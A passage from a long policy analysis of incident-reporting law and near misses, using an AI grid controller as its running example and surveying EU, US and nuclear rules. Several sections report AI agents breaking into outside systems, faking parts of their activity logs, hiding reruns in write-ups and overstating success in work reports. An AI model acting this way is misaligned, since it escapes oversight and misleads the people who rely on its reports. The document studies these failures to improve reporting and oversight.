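| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, the software's maker, once it knows | An attacker exploited a flaw in its product |
| UK bill, power company | Probably not | No significant impact is likely any more |
| UK bill, if this were a data centre | Probably, if "could have had" stays in | It could have had a significant impact |
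| CIRCIA, 2024 draft | Probably not | The intruder was gone before doing anything more |
| CIP-008 | Yes, if the control system is important enough | The intruder compromised it |

Under NIS2, the operator can argue that an intruder with only eight seconds of access was never capable of causing a blackout. The authority can reply that anyone who can send commands to the switches is capable of causing one, and that only the AI prevented it. Both positions fit the directive's text, but they differ on whether to take the AI into account when judging what the intruder was capable of.

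The deadlines also depend on a person finding out. The clock starts under NIS2 when the operator becomes aware of the incident, under CIRCIA when it reasonably believes one has occurred, and under CIP-008 when it determines that one has. If the AI closes the case and nobody reads the log, the operator can claim that none of these has happened. Lawmakers could require someone to review the AI's log every day and start the clock at that review. This would be more practical than starting it when the software detects the incident, because a one-hour deadline could then pass while the staff were asleep.

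A fast defence can also keep useful information from the authorities. If a second power company in Britain had no AI and found the same intruder after three weeks, it would probably have to report the attack, because it couldn't rule out that the intruder had left something behind to cause serious damage later. The authorities would then hear of the attack three weeks late, and only from the company with the weaker defence. If most operators used AI defenders, reports might fall while attacks were increasing.

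The repair weakens the attacked company's case for secrecy, since its own flaw is closed. Every other company that runs the software is still exposed and would benefit from hearing about the flaw within hours. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the software's maker to report only once it knows, and NIS2 doesn't require the operator to tell the maker about a blocked attack. If an AI found and fixed the flaw before anyone used it, there would be even less to report. In the February debate, the MP Emily Darlington asked how other companies with the same equipment would learn of a newly discovered hardware flaw. Narayan answered that the duty would depend on how severely the flaw had affected, or might affect, network and information systems.

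A clearer trigger would be how far the intruder got. The form CISA introduced on 9 November already describes attacks in terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose, from getting into a network to causing damage. A rule could require a report whenever an intruder gained the ability to send commands to equipment, even if the AI cut them off within a second. The operator could usually establish this from its log without estimating what would have happened next, and phishing emails and password guesses would not trigger a report. The rule would still miss some serious attacks, because a good defender often stops intruders at the first step, before anyone can tell whether they were targeting the switches or the payroll.

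## What AI laws require when no harm occurred

Cybersecurity law would treat the eight-second AI defender as one more safeguard. Laws written specifically for AI mostly address harm that the AI itself might do, so an AI that prevents harm should rarely trigger them, and their wording largely confirms this. However, several can require a report even when nobody has been hurt.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Can an event without harm be reportable? |
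|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Company that provides a high-risk AI system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation that uses the system | Without undue delay | Yes, if the AI itself may be dangerous |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a very powerful general-purpose model | Without undue delay | Not on the Act's wording |
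| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers that signed it | 2 to 15 days for serious incidents | Indirectly, if the developer judges it important enough |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes, for one kind of deception |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Developer of a frontier model | 72 hours, from early 2027 | Yes, for the same kind of deception |

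### The EU AI Act and the power company

Under the AI Act, a serious incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition excludes near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, and it may also exclude some real blackouts. If the controller failed and the city lost power for three hours, the company could argue that the disruption was reversible, although a death caused by the outage would count.

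Article 73 places the duty to report on the *provider*, here the company that built the controller. The operator is a *deployer* under the Act, and Article 26 requires it to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, and then the authorities.

Article 26 also contains the Act's nearest equivalent to a near-miss duty. If the operator has reason to think that using the AI as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system, even if nothing has happened yet. If a physics check blocks an order from the controller that would have overloaded the line, the operator might have to report this as a sign that the controller is dangerous. The operator would not have to report the overload that the controller averted on the hot evening, because it is not a sign of danger from the controller. Reporting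 also means switching the system off, so an operator whose network depends on the controller has a strong reason to decide that one blocked order does not show that the controller is dangerous.

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. An inspector who asked for the logs before they were deleted could therefore probably find the averted blackout, if the logs were detailed enough.

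These duties apply only if the controller counts as high-risk. The Act puts AI in that category when it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act's recitals, such a component protects the infrastructure but isn't necessary for it to function. A program that steps in only to prevent overloads fits this description well. If a controller also runs the network all day, its provider could argue that the network needs it to function and that the rules therefore don't apply, even though a failure of that controller could do more damage.

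The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted this year, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure. Even then, Article 73 will require providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### Near misses in the EU's code for general-purpose AI

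A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and it does define near misses.

The code doesn't require developers to report every near miss, however. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a near miss matters under the code only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that it materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. The developer then updates its safety documents, and the AI Office learns of the near miss from the update. So developers, who are the ones able to see safety problems, also choose which to escalate.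 Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of EU and Californian law by Gomez and colleagues, who call this *detection asymmetry*.

If the grid controller were built on such a model, the model's developer would probably never hear about the hot evening, because nothing in the code would require the power company to mention it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

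- Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury.
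- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply when no harm has occurred. Earlier versions of California's bill were broader, but amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* noted that New York's bill at the time still required reports of hacking that had only the potential to cause serious harm. New York and Illinois later adopted California's definition.

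A power company has no obligations under these laws unless it trains a frontier model itself. If it buys a controller from a company that does, the laws cover that developer, but an emergency that the controller averted still fits none of the four descriptions.

SB 53 requires two regular reports. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are due whether or not an incident has occurred, but they describe what a model might do and needn't include a count of close calls. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. That report will contain little if few events meet the law's definition of an incident.

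### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar duties in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States and China because they wanted to know how places without a leading AI developer govern models built elsewhere. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills using the same terms, and read the original texts instead of summaries. They recorded a jurisdiction as having no rule only after completing the search, and outside experts checked the results.

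The search found 101 relevant documents, containing 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, and 19 of the 27 provisions stated no consequence for failing to report. No document imposed a binding duty to report a near miss. Two non-binding documents, the EU code and guidance from South Korea, covered harm that had not happened yet. Under the Korean guidance, financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could become a systemic risk "may occur". Companies following it don't first have to judge whether the event was material, as they do under the EU code.

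The survey's result is narrower than it sounds. The survey covered rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so it left out nuclear and railway rules that apply regardless of what device acted. It also counted a reporting duty only if serious harm was among the triggers, so it would have excluded a law triggered solely by near misses.

Schwab and colleagues found no rule that requires anyone to combine reports from different companies. If five utilities each had a minor problem with the same controller, no authority would have the job of noticing the pattern. This related gap matters more for an operator with a weak power line.

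Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries in a report published in November. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment scored both activities together, so the number that share near misses could be smaller.

### Who heard about the Hugging Face incident

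An incident this summer tested the thresholds in California and Europe. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken in during an internal test.

California did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. There were no reported injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI in a test that was not designed to provoke this, but doubted that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.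 A later outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe was materially higher.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive, and what this implies about catastrophic risk, before it knows whether to report, even though the authorities need reports to answer these questions. The Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to leave out a stolen laptop, but a less convincing one to leave out an AI that broke into another company without anyone instructing it to.

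OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably didn't cover it. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

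According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on two other incidents. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. In the other, independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report narrowly.

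In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office, which had gained its enforcement powers only in August, sent both companies formal requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were contesting whether the EU's AI Act applied at all.

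In the Hugging Face incident, the agents did get into another company's systems, so it was not an averted failure. But if a break-in can fall below the threshold, an attempt that a safeguard stops in time will fall further below it. For now, reports of harmless events depend largely on the developer. Anthropic told the US government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, none of which the department processed. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox.

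### Proposals since July, and objections to them

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. It also recommends extending reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure and share the lessons with competitors. The brief also proposes a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

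In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have given developers 15 days to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would shorten this to 72 hours and override the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception against the developer and loss of control, even if no harm occurred. A report would need to contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The bill would thus produce more reports than state law does, but the office receiving them could do little to follow them up because it would have no power to demand documents.

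In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. It is unclear whether this demand is legally binding. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents, and that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition the three states share.

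In mid-October, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. They define a *control incident* as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the measures meant to limit or oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near-miss* falls short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies can share both with the three agencies. The near-miss definition is probably the clearest official one in AI so far, but it covers only dangers that come from the AI.

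Hoefer objects to detailed reports on legal grounds. A candid account of what failed, and of what the engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, so a company might write less down or investigate less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger if a duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. The company can then avoid reports by assessing less.

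The number of near misses is also a problem. A developer may run thousands of agents in tests, and many of them will try something that a safeguard blocks. If every blocked attempt creates a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, agencies will receive far more reports than they can use, and the developer with the best monitoring will look the least safe because it detects the most attempts. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports for less urgent events, with anonymised totals where possible, and a brief first notice for urgent ones while the company deals with the problem. For blocked attempts, regular totals seem more suitable than separate reports, which GovAI's recommendation could be read to require.

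Totals can also be hard to interpret, however, because the count of escape attempts will fall whether developers train models to stop trying or the models learn to try only when nobody is watching. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that some models have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to prevent this.

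Matias and Zhang also think that New York's law is wrong to select models by the resources needed to train them, because the danger from an agent depends on how independently it acts, where it works and which tools it can use. The developer of a model that anyone can download may never see what goes wrong. They therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which could include the operator of a power network.

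Even that would not cover the hot evening, because the proposals all concern things an AI did wrong or nearly did wrong.

### Self-driving vehicles

Rules for self-driving cars come closer to covering emergencies the AI averted, because regulators want to know how well the car drives, and near misses help show that.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The car must carry a recorder that notes the time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or has a severe failure. The recorder also notes the start and end of each *emergency manoeuvre*, which the system performs to avoid or soften an imminent collision. It will have an entry even if the car brakes in time and the driver, watching a film, doesn't notice. But this is only a log, and the recorder overwrites its oldest entries once it is full.

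Under UN guidance on automated driving, manufacturers should also monitor their cars in service and report to the authorities. The guidance distinguishes safety-critical occurrences, such as crashes with injuries, from lesser ones, such as emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision. It therefore treats an emergency averted by the AI as relevant to safety, which none of the general AI laws above does. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles include in-service reporting, as does a draft regulation on automated driving that a UN working party approved in January 2026.

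In the United States, the federal reporting order for automated vehicles applies only to crashes, but California requires more. Companies testing self-driving cars there used to file a yearly list of *disengagements*, in which the system gave up control or the test driver took over for safety. The figures were hard to compare because companies disagreed about which takeovers counted, and a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers.

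California's current rules instead require companies to report system failures and hard braking. A system failure is a fault that prevents the automation from driving reliably. It can occur without a crash, for example when a car detects that a sensor has stopped working, pulls over and parks safely. If the car has no driver, it has averted an emergency on its own, and the company may not know until it notices where the car is.

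Hard braking is a convenient trigger for reporting because a sensor can measure it, and nobody has to estimate what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. But the count mixes different events. A car may brake hard because a child runs into the road, because its software detected a parked truck too late, or because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. If a fleet braked hard 400 times in ten million miles before a software update and 200 times over the same distance afterward, the new software might be detecting trucks sooner, or it might be slower to brake for children. A regulator would need crash figures or recordings of individual events to find out which.

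The count of hard-braking events will also fall as the cars get better at anticipating trouble, just as a train's automatic brakes act less often when software slows the train first. But a large fleet drives enough miles for a regulator to check whether crashes fall along with hard braking. A regulator can't do the same check for blackouts in a city that expects only one every 25 years.

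## Establishing what was averted and how close it came

An operator that reports an averted blackout is making a claim about something that did not happen. Railroads already have to judge whether it is "reasonable to assume" that a brake application prevented an accident, and Entergy Louisiana's count of 536 prevented outages rests on a similar judgement. On the hot evening, the only evidence is the controller's own forecast that the line would exceed its limit in nine minutes. Checking the claim means finding out whether the line would have overloaded, and what else could have prevented a blackout if it had.

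### Replaying the evening without the AI

The next morning, the operator can load the network's state from just before the controller acted into a simulator and replay the evening with the three switches left where they were. The replay can use the city's metered demand, which the controller had to predict. If the line exceeds its limit after eight or ten minutes, the controller's forecast was about right. If the load peaks at 97% of the limit, the rerouting was unnecessary, and the operator shouldn't count the evening as an averted failure.

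Some things remain unknown, such as how much wind was cooling the line and how fast staff would have responded to an alarm. The operator can run the replay a thousand times with different assumptions about them. If the line overloads in 700 runs, the operator should report a 70% chance of an overload, not a certainty.

Before trusting the result, an engineer should also replay the evening with the controller's action included. If the simulator can't reproduce what the sensors recorded, it is not reliable for predicting what would have happened without that action. The simulator also should not use the controller's own model of the network. If that model has the wrong limit for the line, the replay will repeat the mistake and wrongly confirm that an emergency was coming.

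As a cruder check, the operator could look up evenings with similar load and weather from before it installed the controller, and count how often the line passed its limit. This works for the first year or two, but then the network changes and there are no recent evenings without the controller to compare. The defibrillator trial solved this problem by assigning settings at random. A power operator can't randomly allow blackouts, but on evenings with plenty of spare capacity it could vary how early the controller acts and see how many forecast overloads fade on their own.

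Neither method works for a single correction by a controller that makes thousands a day. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with harm that AI causes. It applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents and found that "would this have happened but for the AI?" could not be answered for a single conversation or a single faked image, so it assessed incidents with the same root cause as a group. An operator could likewise replay a whole afternoon instead of one correction, but it would have to choose what to put in the AI's place. Almost any afternoon ends badly with no control at all, so the fairer comparison is with the older automatic control that the operator would otherwise be using.

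### How the US nuclear regulator scores a close call

Even if an overload was certain to happen without the controller, it may have been unlikely to cause a blackout if there were other safeguards. For decades, the NRC has measured how close events at nuclear plants came to an accident. In 1978 a review committee recommended that it analyse real events as possible first steps of an accident, and after Three Mile Island it set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so.

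NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure, which begins with the written reports that plants file within 60 days. Idaho National Laboratory screens out about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst uses NRC's computer model of the plant, which contains the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would damage the reactor core and the probability of each failure. The analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed and leaves everything else at its usual probability of failure, including equipment that worked that day. The model then calculates the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that such an event ends in core damage. The analyst also considers whether the staff could have repaired or bypassed the failed equipment in time.

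If a safeguard was broken but wasn't needed during that time, the analyst calculates how much the failure raised the probability of core damage while the safeguard was out of action. In either case, an event is normally a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a *significant precursor* if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

The threshold for counting a shutdown or similar event as a precursor can be higher. If a plant's model puts the chance of core damage from a lasting loss of normal cooling above 1 in a million, that figure becomes the threshold. A transformer fire that shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana in March 2024 was not a precursor, because its estimated chance of core damage was 6 in a million and Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. Since 1988 this rule has excluded shutdowns in which all the safety equipment was available. NRC therefore later treats many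 of the automatic shutdowns that plants must report within four hours as posing little risk.

Significant precursors are rare enough for NRC to report them to Congress. The last one through 2024 was in 2002 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where NRC put the probability of core damage from a set of faults, including a damaged reactor vessel head, at 6 in 1,000. An earlier case at Catawba in South Carolina is more like the power network. In February 1996 a transformer shorted out during a storm and a reactor lost its outside power. Both emergency diesel generators started, but the staff needed two hours and 25 minutes to connect one of them, and until then the plant depended on the other. NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

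Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts looked closely at 24 and classified nine as precursors. A tenth precursor came from inspectors, who examined a failed diesel generator that the plant had not reported in writing. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, and their frequency showed no significant trend. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, which a simple count would not show.

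### Scoring the hot evening

The arithmetic in earlier sections treated every miss by the controller as a blackout. Suppose instead that the network has two more safeguards. A large battery in the city can take over part of the load, but it fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, an emergency scheme disconnects a few districts to save the rest, and this fails 1 time in 50. If the controller had not acted and the two safeguards fail independently, the chance of a city-wide blackout would have been 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000.

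Two weeks later the same line is about to overload by the same amount, and the controller moves the same three switches. This time the battery is out for maintenance, so if the controller did not act, only the disconnection scheme could prevent a blackout. The chance of a blackout in that case is 1 in 50, a hundred times higher than on the first evening, although the controller does the same thing both times.

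If this happened once in a year with 40 overloads, the year's scores would add up to 39/5,000 + 1/50, or 0.0278. The evening with the missing battery would account for 72% of the total, much as two events dominate the NRC's figures.

These scores leave the controller out, so they measure how much the city relied on it. NRC's method would keep the controller in the calculation at its usual miss rate. With one miss in 200, the chances of a blackout fall to 1 in a million on the ordinary evening and 1 in 10,000 on the evening without the battery. This is a better measure of how close the blackout came, but a regulator should see both figures because the operator may have little evidence for the miss rate.

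The NRC's other measure, for safeguards that break while they aren't needed, also applies here. If the battery is unavailable for three weeks, the operator should expect about 2.3 overloads in that time. The added chance of a blackout is 2.3 × 1/200 × (1/50 − 1/5,000), or about 1 in 4,400, even if no overload occurs. A rule that requires reports only when the controller acts would leave this risk unreported.

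The operator may also have to correct a score later. Suppose the battery fails its monthly test on 1 August, and engineers conclude that it had not worked since early July. If the hot evening was in mid-July, the evening's score rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. NRC's analysts look for such overlaps in the plant's other reports, going back a year at most. NRC acknowledges that they can miss some, because plants don't usually file a report when one component fails and its duplicate still works.

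### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of 1 in 5,000 is too low if the battery and the disconnection scheme can fail for the same reason. Both may receive orders over one communications link, run software from one supplier or overheat on the same evening. Suppose that the link is down on 1 occasion in 500, which disables both, and that their failure rates already include this. Each then fails for reasons of its own on about 0.8% and 1.8% of occasions respectively, and the chance that both fail is

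0.002 + 0.008 × 0.018 ≈ 0.0021, or about 1 in 470.

The table gives the chance of a blackout in each case.

| Condition of the network | If the controller does not act | With a controller that misses 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards available and independent | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both available, but with a shared link | 1 in 470 | 1 in 93,000 |
| Battery out for maintenance | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |

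The link causes more than 90% of the risk in the middle row, so another battery on the same link would hardly help. Reactors at a nuclear plant can share equipment too. In 2024, a faulty part in one diesel generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania counted as a precursor at both reactors.

An AI controller can add shared causes of failure. A sensor that reads three degrees low may mislead both the controller and the software that decides when to disconnect districts. The figures in the last column of the table would then be too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the controller's misses were independent of the other failures. Staff are also a safeguard, but they lose practice as the controller takes over their work, so a failure rate measured before the controller was installed will understate how often they fail now.

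Most operators would have to guess some of these numbers, because low failure rates take many trials to measure. An engineer needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that a battery fails less than once in 100. But the scores can be wrong by a factor of five and still distinguish an ordinary evening from one that came a hundred times closer to an emergency.

### What the log has to contain

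Both the replay and the score depend on what the operator recorded at the time. Gomez and colleagues make the general point that a reporting trigger can't work if it needs data that nobody holds. For the power network, a useful log would contain at least the following:

| Entry | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings and switch positions, with exact times | Start the replay from the right place |
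| Forecast of what would happen without action | Compare it with the replay |
| Orders sent, and what the equipment then did | Find orders that a stuck switch never carried out |
| Alternatives considered | See how many other ways out remained |
| Software version and settings | Tell a change in the AI from a change in the network |
| State of the other safeguards | Calculate the score |

The alternatives available to the controller help show how close the emergency came. If the controller rejected eleven switching plans because each would have overloaded another line, and the twelfth worked, the network was almost out of options. The same three switch movements would be much less worrying if all twelve plans had worked. Some neural networks produce a single action without comparing any others. An engineer can still test alternatives in the simulator afterwards, and can rerun the controller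 on the saved readings if the operator has kept the old software itself, not just its version number. Decisions made by AI agents are harder to reconstruct, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the agents' existing memory systems may not support an investigation, particularly when several agents work together.

The EU AI Act requires less of the automatic logs of high-risk systems. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act doesn't require them to include sensor readings or rejected alternatives. It specifies the contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. A controller's provider could therefore argue that a much less detailed log than the one above complies.

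Providers and deployers must both keep logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short for power networks, because they are under the most strain at certain times of year. An operator could delete the record of a hot July evening the following January, before there is another summer to compare it with. In the earlier example of the slowly growing overload, logs from the six months before the controller reached its maximum would start when it was already diverting 45 megawatts. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, but that describes the product, not what it did on a given evening. An operator that keeps logs for longer could save storage by keeping full readings only for the hours around each averted emergency and hourly summaries for the rest of the time.

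### When an AI writes the report

An AI could turn the controller's log into a draft report within seconds. Software that moves switches usually can't write, so the report would probably come from a language model that reads the log, or from an AI agent that both runs the equipment and describes what it did. Most evidence on how accurately such models describe their work comes from programming and research tasks, and much of it is discouraging.

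Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that agents had written for real developers against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated success. One agent reported that it had fixed a database error, but the developer restarted the server and got the same error. The agent had changed the code, but its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. A report on the hot evening could easily overstate success too, by saying that the controller prevented a blackout when the log contains only a forecast and three switch movements.

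Agents also leave things out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. No one had pressured the agents to lie. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

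In October, Epoch AI published a case in which an AI's notes contradict the impression its report gives. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models had to invent a better way of training AI. Both struggled and repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them. The write-ups contained little that was directly untrue, so a reader without the training records could not have spotted the problem. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better by partly rebuilding a published method, but it didn't mention that either.

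*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' plans and reports with the logs of what they did. The reports covered only a small share of the actions. They were fairly accurate when an agent had followed its plan, but when it had not, they were skewed towards what it had planned. On the power network, a report like this would describe three planned switch movements even though one switch had stuck and the controller had improvised.

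The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that the evidence on research agents comes almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single AI judge. Smyth and colleagues counted the unopened files directly from the records, but they too used an AI judge to decide which final responses were misleading. One switching operation is also easier to describe than hours of programming. Still, the agents' errors mostly overstate their success, and a safety report should not err in that direction.

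Developers are trying to train models to admit their mistakes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a model that gives its normal answer and then writes a separate "confession". The training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting that it cheated or ignored an instruction earns the model a reward. OpenAI found that this made misbehaviour considerably easier to see in tests designed to provoke it, but that models failed to confess more often when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. Confusion is the greater worry for a power network. A controller with the wrong limit for a line has no mistake to confess, because its actions were correct according to its own model of the network.

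### Records the AI cannot change

Automated monitoring also has gaps when no AI is describing its own work. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Monitoring might work better for a mature power controller, but users often noticed when a model's answers were wrong, and they would have nothing to notice if a controller rerouted power for a bad reason and the lights stayed on.

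The operator therefore needs records that neither the controller nor the AI writing the report can alter. Switches can log their own movements, relays can record the current at each end of the line, and a separate computer can store both records, timestamped by its own clock. Investigators could reconstruct what happened on China Airlines Flight 006 because the aircraft carried a separate flight recorder. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

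With such records, software can check a draft before an engineer signs it. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. On a scale that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, it scored 93%, about 13 points higher than the same AI model scored when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The checker can't detect errors in the record itself. If the line's temperature sensor reads three degrees low, the log, the replay and the report may all match and be wrong. To find that error, the operator needs a second temperature sensor on the line, one that the controller doesn't use.

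## Alarm fatigue: when reports are too many to read

Even an accurate report doesn't help a reader who has stopped paying attention. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. The staff kept the unit running for about five hours, until a pipe broke and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two people at the controls had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

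*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by the British safety regulator HSE, lists excessive alarms as one of several causes. It also lists poor maintenance, screens that gave no overview of the process, and the decision to keep running a unit that should have been shut down. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, but staff would have had a better chance of noticing the important ones.

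### How many alarms a person can handle

Two documents now set the usual limits. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, first published its guideline 191 in 1999, and the fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard ISA 18.2 followed in 2009. According to the equipment maker ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared the guideline with what staff received in practice:

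| | EEMUA | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Alarms active at any time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

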